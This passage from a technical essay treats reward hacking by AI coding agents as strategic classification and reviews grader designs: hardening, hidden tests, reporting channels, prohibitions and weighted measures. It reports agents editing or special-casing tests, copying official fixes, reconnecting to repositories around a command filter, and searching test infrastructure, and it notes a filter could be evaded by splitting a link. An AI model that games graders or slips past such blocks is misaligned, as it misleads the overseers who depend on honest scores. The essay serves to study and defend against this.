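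The simplest case takes a few lines. The prompt contains n examples, each with an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, and the task is to predict the output for a new input x. Ordinary gradient descent would fit a linear rule y = w·x, starting from w = 0, by reducing the average squared error. With half the average squared error as the loss and a learning rate of η, the first step gives

w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for the new input is

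w·x = (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The second formula compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier outputs, weighted by similarity. A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates one piece of text to another, computes this kind of sum.

Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow the rule y = 3x, and η is 0.2. The first step gives w = 0.1 × (3 + 12) = 1.5. A second layer can take another step to reach 2.25, and a third can reach 2.625. Each step halves the remaining error, so ten layers can reduce it to about 0.1% of its starting value in a single pass through the network.

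Lv, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gradient Barrier*, apply this idea to strategic classification with a method called GLIM. They prove that a simplified attention layer can reproduce both Contestant's gradient step, which changes its features, and Jury's, which changes its rule. The proofs assume a linear rule and show only that suitable weights exist, not that a trained language model has them. The researchers also found GLIM's updates very similar to real gradient steps, but this is weak evidence about the mechanism, because two methods that solve the same problem well tend to arrive at similar answers. GLIM's practical success is in improving Jury's classification. On a set of phishing addresses, GPT-4o classified 86.5% correctly when it took manipulation into account and 79.1% when it did not.

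If agents do learn this way, they can still learn quickly. Reinforcement learning was slow in the earlier example because the exploit was rare at first. The steps a network takes within a prompt avoid this problem because they fit examples already in the prompt, and the network can take dozens of them before it writes a word.

A gradient step is not a best response. In Lv and colleagues' formula, one step moves every rejected applicant in the direction that the rule rewards. With a pass mark of 60, it would move an applicant who starts at 20, whose best response is to stay there, and it could leave one who starts at 50 short of the mark or carry them past it. Further steps can correct this when the payoff is smooth. A test suite that returns only pass or fail provides no gradient to follow, so an agent that exploits one on its first attempt probably did so another way, such as by reading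 the code and reasoning about it.

### Testing one agent

An evaluator can look for habit by comparing how often an agent exploits a familiar flaw and an invented one. The familiar flaw might be a short list of visible test inputs that the agent can special-case. The invented one could be a scoring script that awards full marks whenever the number of lines in a log file is divisible by seven. Training is very unlikely to have rewarded exploiting that flaw. Both exploits should always succeed and take about the same small amount of work. The instructions should forbid both, and honest work should be equally hard in the two versions. The evaluator then runs each version at low and high reasoning effort. The exploit rates below are hypothetical, with 200 episodes in each cell.

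| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar flaw | 58% | 62% |
| Invented flaw | 12% | 41% |

Extra reasoning raised the exploit rate by 4 points for the familiar flaw and by 29 for the invented one. The 25-point difference has a 95% interval of about 12 to 38 if the episodes are independent. An agent with only habits would have had an exploit rate near zero throughout the second row. This agent seems to exploit the familiar flaw largely from habit, but it can also find a new one when it can reason for longer.

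These results cannot separate fresh reasoning from a learned rule, because either would lead the agent to exploit the invented flaw. Separating them requires a checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning, which usually only the developer has. The evaluator should run the checkpoint twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with an instruction to use any flaw it can find. If the checkpoint exploits the invented flaw only when told to, it already had the skill, and the later training made it inclined to use it. If the checkpoint fails even when told to, the comparison is uninformative, because the later model may exploit more just because it is better at reading code.

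## Design the grader for agents that respond at once

When an agent can exploit a grader in its first episode, the designer has no chance to intervene as the problem grows. Most work on strategic classification assumes this immediate response, so it rarely addresses designers who have time to react.

### Whoever adapts more slowly moves first

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) drops that assumption. In its model, both sides learn over time, and the side that adapts more slowly in effect moves first. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find the emails that get past it best, so its designer must choose a filter that will still work after they have done so. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers in effect move first. The filter will have caught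 up with any new trick long before their next change, so they should choose emails that will do well against the filter after it has retrained on them.

Let θ be the rule, μ the agents' behaviour, L(μ, θ) the designer's loss and R(μ, θ) the agents' loss. Each side has a best response to the other, μ_BR(θ) for the agents and θ_BR(μ) for the designer. When the designer moves first, the outcome is

θ* = argmin over θ of L(μ_BR(θ), θ)

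In words, the designer picks the rule that does best once the agents have adapted to it. When the agents move first, the outcome is

μ* = argmin over μ of R(μ, θ_BR(μ))

Here the agents pick the behaviour that serves them best once the designer has adapted to it. Game theorists call both outcomes Stackelberg equilibria.

The designer can do better by moving second, and sometimes the agents do better too. In a simple version of one of the paper's examples, a designer predicts an outcome from a feature whose true weight is 1, and agents can inflate that feature by up to 2 units. If the designer moves first, agents inflate the feature by the full 2 units, so the designer's best choice is a weight of 0.2. The designer's loss, excluding random noise, is then 0.4, and the agents raise their predicted outcome by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the agents move first, they inflate the feature by only 1 unit, because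 inflating it further would lead the designer to give it even less weight. The designer then sets the weight at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.25, and the agents gain 0.5.

A language model that meets a grader once has no reason to hold back like this. Zrnic and colleagues assume agents who return many times and, over a long run, do about as well on average as the best fixed behaviour would have done. An agent with frozen weights has one episode, and nothing the designer changes afterwards affects its score. The paper also lets the designer choose to adapt faster than the agents, but nobody repairs a grader in the middle of an episode. Some of its guarantees also need agents to continue from where they left off. If agents start afresh in each period with a fixed time to adapt, as a model does in each new episode, the designer's extra loss grows in proportion to the number of periods.

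A designer who faces immediate responders moves first by default and has to predict μ_BR(θ) before releasing the grader. A policy in training fits the model of a gradual learner better, because it carries its weights from one update to the next. A developer who reads a sample of attempts every few updates may well adapt faster than the policy, and can correct the grader while the exploit is still rare.

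### What a five-day repair costs

Suppose a grader scores 1,000 episodes a day and has a flaw that developers fix five days after release. If agents exploit the flaw in 30% of episodes from the start, it corrupts 5 × 300 = 1,500 scores before the fix. If the exploit rate instead climbs evenly from 0 to 30% over 60 days, it reaches only 2.5% by the end of the fifth day and averages 1.25% over those five days, so the flaw corrupts about 60 scores.

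This comparison overstates the advantage of the gradual case, because it assumes that the designer knows about the flaw on the day of release, and a rare exploit is harder to notice. Suppose the designer reads 20 random episodes at the end of each day and begins the repair after finding the first exploit. With immediate responders, the designer almost certainly finds one on the first day, and the flaw corrupts 1,800 scores in six days. With gradual learners, the designer has to read for four days to have a better-than-even chance of finding one. If the repair begins then, it ends on day nine, after about 200 corrupted scores. The gradual case still corrupts fewer scores, but by a factor of nine instead of 24.

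Designers can catch immediate exploitation more easily in a trial than exploitation that is learned gradually. If agents exploit a grader 30% of the time from the start, ten trial episodes have a 97% chance of containing at least one exploit. Ten episodes with a gradual learner would reveal almost nothing, because its exploit rate starts close to zero. A designer who expects immediate responders should therefore run the actual model against the actual grader before release, fix any exploits that appear, and repeat the trial, because each fix creates a new grader with a new best response.

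The trial has to resemble real use. Claude Fable 5.2 had a 7% exploit rate when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. At that rate, ten episodes have only about a 52% chance of revealing the flaw.

### Removing the flaw

The most reliable way to stop an exploit is to make it fail, as Thaman's hardening measures did for most exploits in that benchmark. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes routine measures of this kind for software tasks. In training and evaluation, models had copied existing fixes from a project's version history, leftover build files and a parallel copy of the source code. The developers deleted all of these, along with installed copies of the project. They also isolated the protected test files and restored them so that an agent's edits could not affect the final score.

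But when one exploit stops working, an agent that best-responds takes its next-best action, which may be another exploit. In the earlier hard task, the exploit nets 4 and reporting failure nets 0. Suppose the grader has a second flaw that takes 3 units of effort to exploit and nets 2. Repairing only the first flaw would move the agent to the second and leave its exploit rate unchanged.

Qwen (2026), the team that develops Alibaba's models, saw such a shift while training Qwen3-Coder-Next. The team had removed the references in each project that could lead an agent to later versions containing the fix. Later in training, agents tried to reconnect the project to GitHub, where the public copy was, or to download it again with other commands. The team could not cut off the network, because agents needed it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that contained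 both a repository link and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent what was prohibited. It then found by manual inspection that the exploits had effectively disappeared. A stronger model might still have found a way past the filter, since text matching is in principle easy to get around, for instance by assembling the link from two pieces.

Those new routes emerged during reinforcement learning, so Qwen's result is evidence that agents that learn gradually shift to new routes. Gui observed a shift within single runs, where the weights stay fixed. Gui's 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Models typically began with an honest attempt, and when it stalled they searched the version history, then its raw storage, then the whole disk. Gui had closed all these routes, so the searches gained nothing, but if a designer had closed only the obvious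 one, a model could have used another within the same episode.

Blocking an exploit early may still keep a model from learning to rely on it. Throughout training, *SWE-Master* (2026) intercepted the model's attempts to fetch the official fix and returned a warning. When it later allowed the forbidden commands, the model scored slightly worse than it did without them. The paper suggests that the model may never have learned to use them well. An agent that worked out exploits anew in each episode would have benefited from the commands immediately.

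A list of forbidden commands is a weak design for agents that respond at once. A better design changes what the grader relies on, for example by copying the submission into a separate environment and testing it there with clean files. This defeats every exploit that works by altering the agent's own workspace, including those nobody has thought of.

### Tests that the agent cannot see

Clean test files do not prevent special-casing, because an agent only has to read the tests to do it. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful exploits, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those problems. This worked best for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that exploit mainly by editing tests, but special-casing was still possible. Feedback involves a similar trade-off. Allowing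 several submissions raised the average pass rate on the original problems from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the exploit rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

As a compromise, the designer can let the agent work with some tests and hold out others that also count toward the score. Held-out tests detected exploits poorly for Gabor and colleagues, but they can be more useful as part of the score. If special-casing passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones, it cannot earn a pass, and an agent that knows this has no reason to try it. An agent that believes only the visible tests count will special-case anyway and fail, so the score is correct but the episode is wasted. The designer should therefore announce that held-out tests exist, but should not report their result after every submission, because an agent could use those reports to probe the tests.

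### Hiding or publishing the rule

It is harder to decide whether to reveal the rest of the scoring rule, since agents that cannot see a rule will guess it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* gives a theoretical argument for revealing it. In its model, a designer classifies people one at a time, learns each person's true label afterwards, and revises the rule. People who cannot see the current rule respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, in which each rule's weight is multiplied by γ every round. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the designer's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) or by k, where k is the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same features.

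The factor 1/(1 − γ) reflects how slowly the average follows a change. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 10, and after a long history a new rule needs seven rounds to make up more than half of the average. The factor k comes from lost information. In the standard model, people who see the rule and cannot pass it don't move, so the designer observes their true features. People who guess the rule wrongly may move and still fail, and the designer then cannot tell which of k starting points they came from.

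These are worst-case results for designers who use no randomness, so they don't prove that hiding a rule always backfires. The theory also makes two assumptions that fit AI graders badly. It assumes that the designer learns the true quality of every submission, which seldom happens. It also assumes that some available rule makes no mistakes once people have responded to it. A grader with an unrepaired flaw is not such a rule, and publishing its code would reveal the flaw to any agent that can read it.

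The argument about wrong guesses does carry over, as agents showed in July 2026 when they prepared for a transcript check they had only imagined. A sensible approach is to tell agents what counts as success and hide only the particular test cases. For example, a designer could tell an agent that its program must match the specification on inputs it will not see, and that a reviewer will read the code, provided both statements are true. The agent then knows what to aim for but lacks the list of inputs it would need to special-case them. MirrorCode comes close to this design.

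### A way to report an impossible task

In the earlier payoff table, an agent exploits the hard task partly because it gets no reward for an honest report. Designers can raise the reward for reporting without removing the exploit. *ImpossibleBench* tested a simple version of this by letting an agent that found an error in the task end the episode with a fixed phrase asking for human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option reduced performance on the original problems relatively little.

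Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a fuller version on eight newer models. Each model made five attempts per condition at each of the nine EvilGenie problems with faulty tests. In some conditions the agent had a tool for reporting a suspected fault to an independent authority, and in others it had a written policy that prohibited editing tests and hardcoding answers.

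| What the agent had | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One added line in the prompt against exploits | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With the tool and the policy together, six of the eight models never used an exploit. All 19 remaining exploits came from two Gemini models, and 15 involved changes to the test files. One of these models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, exploited somewhat more often than at baseline when it had only the tool or only the policy, so a designer cannot assume that either measure alone helps every model. Gomez also left out six models that exploited in fewer than 8% of baseline runs, so the averages describe only models already prone to exploits.

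A report can help prevent an exploit and also show the designer what to repair. Adding the reports to monitoring of the agents' reasoning and code comments increased the share of episodes that revealed the fault by about 10 percentage points.

The main risk of giving credit for reports is that agents will report tasks that are merely difficult. In the earlier example, if a report is worth 4.5, the agent reports the hard task instead of exploiting it and still works honestly on the easy one, where honest work nets 6. If a report is worth 7, it reports the easy task too. Giving credit only after someone confirms the fault removes most of the incentive for false reports, though checking reports takes time.

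Gomez found no sign that agents were giving up. Independent checks of their solutions showed that they solved 50.6% of the problems without either measure and 52.5% with both. But every problem on which agents had the reporting tool had faulty tests, so the experiment cannot show how often the same agents would blame a sound grader for their own failure. A designer should find that out before giving credit for reports.

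OpenAI has drawn a similar lesson from the July 2026 incident. According to Gomez, its review listed difficult tasks without a safe exit among four patterns behind the agents' behaviour. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the discussion on the agents' message board.

### Forbidding the exploit

A designer can also tell the agent not to cheat, but this used to work badly. In a test that METR published in June 2025, the exploit rate was 80% without added instructions. It stayed at 80% with one added instruction and was 95% with another. Rogero reproduces these figures. METR also found that the rate fell to 70% when it asked the model not to reward hack, and when it used a longer message saying that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. All five rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 runs each. If that was the sample size,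 the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs.

A much larger study from July 2026 found a clear effect. Kouremetis and three co-authors at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles, in which the agent must break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The agents had internet access, and solutions to the puzzles were published online. The researchers audited all 1,518 runs and analysed 1,495, excluding one model's runs under one prompt because the model had mostly stopped without trying.

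| Prompt | Attempted to cheat | Solved honestly | Searched the web for the answer | Searched the test infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 26.1% | 161 runs | 15 runs |
| Cheating forbidden | 18.6% | 36.0% | 76 runs | 29 runs |
| Cheating forbidden in detail, with a threat of automatic failure | 8.5% | 34.4% | 25 runs | 20 runs |

The simple ban contained no threat, so it probably worked by making agents more reluctant to break a norm or by clarifying the task. The severe version also announced monitoring, which makes an exploit seem less likely to pass. Honest solutions became more common under both bans, so some agents had evidently looked up answers to puzzles they could have solved themselves. This fits the view that agents use exploits to save effort.

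Kouremetis suggests that the prompts shifted some cheating from web searches to searches of the test infrastructure. Seven models searched the infrastructure under the severe prompt, which forbade it, after never doing so without a rule. But the total number of runs with such searches rose only from 15 to 20, which could easily be chance, and each model attempted each puzzle only once per prompt. The study is good evidence that bans suppress web searches much more than infrastructure searches, but weak evidence that agents switched from one to the other.

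In the full paper, the four models' increases in attempted cheating under the severe prompt were small enough to be noise, so they are not evidence that the prompt backfired. No model attempted to cheat on more puzzles under the severe prompt than without a rule. The size of the change varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from attempting to cheat on 65% of the puzzles to none, while Grok 4.20 went from 52% to 43%.

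Designers benefit when an agent adjusts to whatever it reads, because it can follow a ban in the first episode that contains it, whereas training a habit away takes many updates. Gomez's results suggest spelling the ban out, since the written policy worked much better than a single line in the prompt. But 11 of the 185 passes under the severe prompt were still successful cheats, so it is better to repair a flaw where possible than to rely on a ban.

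### Weighting the measures so that honest work pays best

Some flaws in a grader can't be fixed. A model acting as a judge may always give a little too much credit for confident explanations, and a finite set of tests will always miss something. In these cases, the designer can combine several imperfect measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out exactly when a combination can make honest effort the best response.

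In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The designer sees only features such as test scores, and each feature rises with the effort spent on certain actions, with diminishing returns. Let α_ki be the amount that a unit of effort on action k contributes to feature i, and let h be honest work. The key quantity is

κ = min Σ_k y_k, subject to Σ_k α_ki y_k ≥ α_hi for every feature i, and y_k ≥ 0

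κ is the smallest amount of effort, spread over any actions, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of honest work does. It is never above 1, because one unit of honest work meets that condition itself. If κ is below 1, the agent can replace honest work with other actions that take less effort and raise every feature at least as much, so no rule that rewards higher features will lead it to do any honest work. If κ equals 1, a weighted sum of the features can make it optimal for the agent to spend its whole budget on honest work.

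Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a class that has a test and homework. Studying improves both scores, while cheating helps only on the test and copying answers helps only on the homework. A coding grader can have the same structure, with one score from visible tests and another from a reviewer. Suppose a unit of honest work adds 2 points to each score, a unit of special-casing adds 3 points to the test score alone, and a unit of effort on persuasive comments adds 3 points to the review score alone. Each exploit raises its own score more than honest work does, but matching one unit of honest work on both scores would take 2/3 of a unit of each exploit, or 4/3 units in total, so honest work takes less effort.

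The weights still have to be right. If the score rises in direct proportion to effort and the tests have weight w, a unit of honest work earns 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 points. A unit of special-casing earns 3w, and a unit of persuasion earns 3(1 − w). Honest work is therefore best when w lies between 1/3 and 2/3. At w = 0.8, special-casing earns 2.4 points, more than honest work does.

Now suppose a more capable model gets 5 points from a unit of either exploit. It can match a unit of honest work with 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 units of exploits, and no choice of weights will help. The designer has to make one of the exploits less productive or add a measure that neither exploit improves. The other methods in this section can help. Held-out tests lower the return on special-casing, and a ban adds a norm cost, which works much like making each unit of the exploit take more effort.

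The theory assumes that the designer knows these returns. The designer can estimate them by instructing some copies of the agent to work honestly and others to exploit one measure at a time, then comparing what each gains for its effort. The theory also deals with graded scores, but *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail rules and to agents that do not fully understand the rule.

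Diminishing returns are the assumption most likely to fail for a coding agent. Editing a test file earns nothing until the edit works, and then it earns full marks on the tests. An agent with ten units of effort could use one on the edit and nine on honest work that raises the review score, and it would do so whenever the tests carried substantial weight. Weighting suits flaws that an agent exploits by degrees, such as a judge's preference for confident prose, but the agent has to be prevented from editing the test files.
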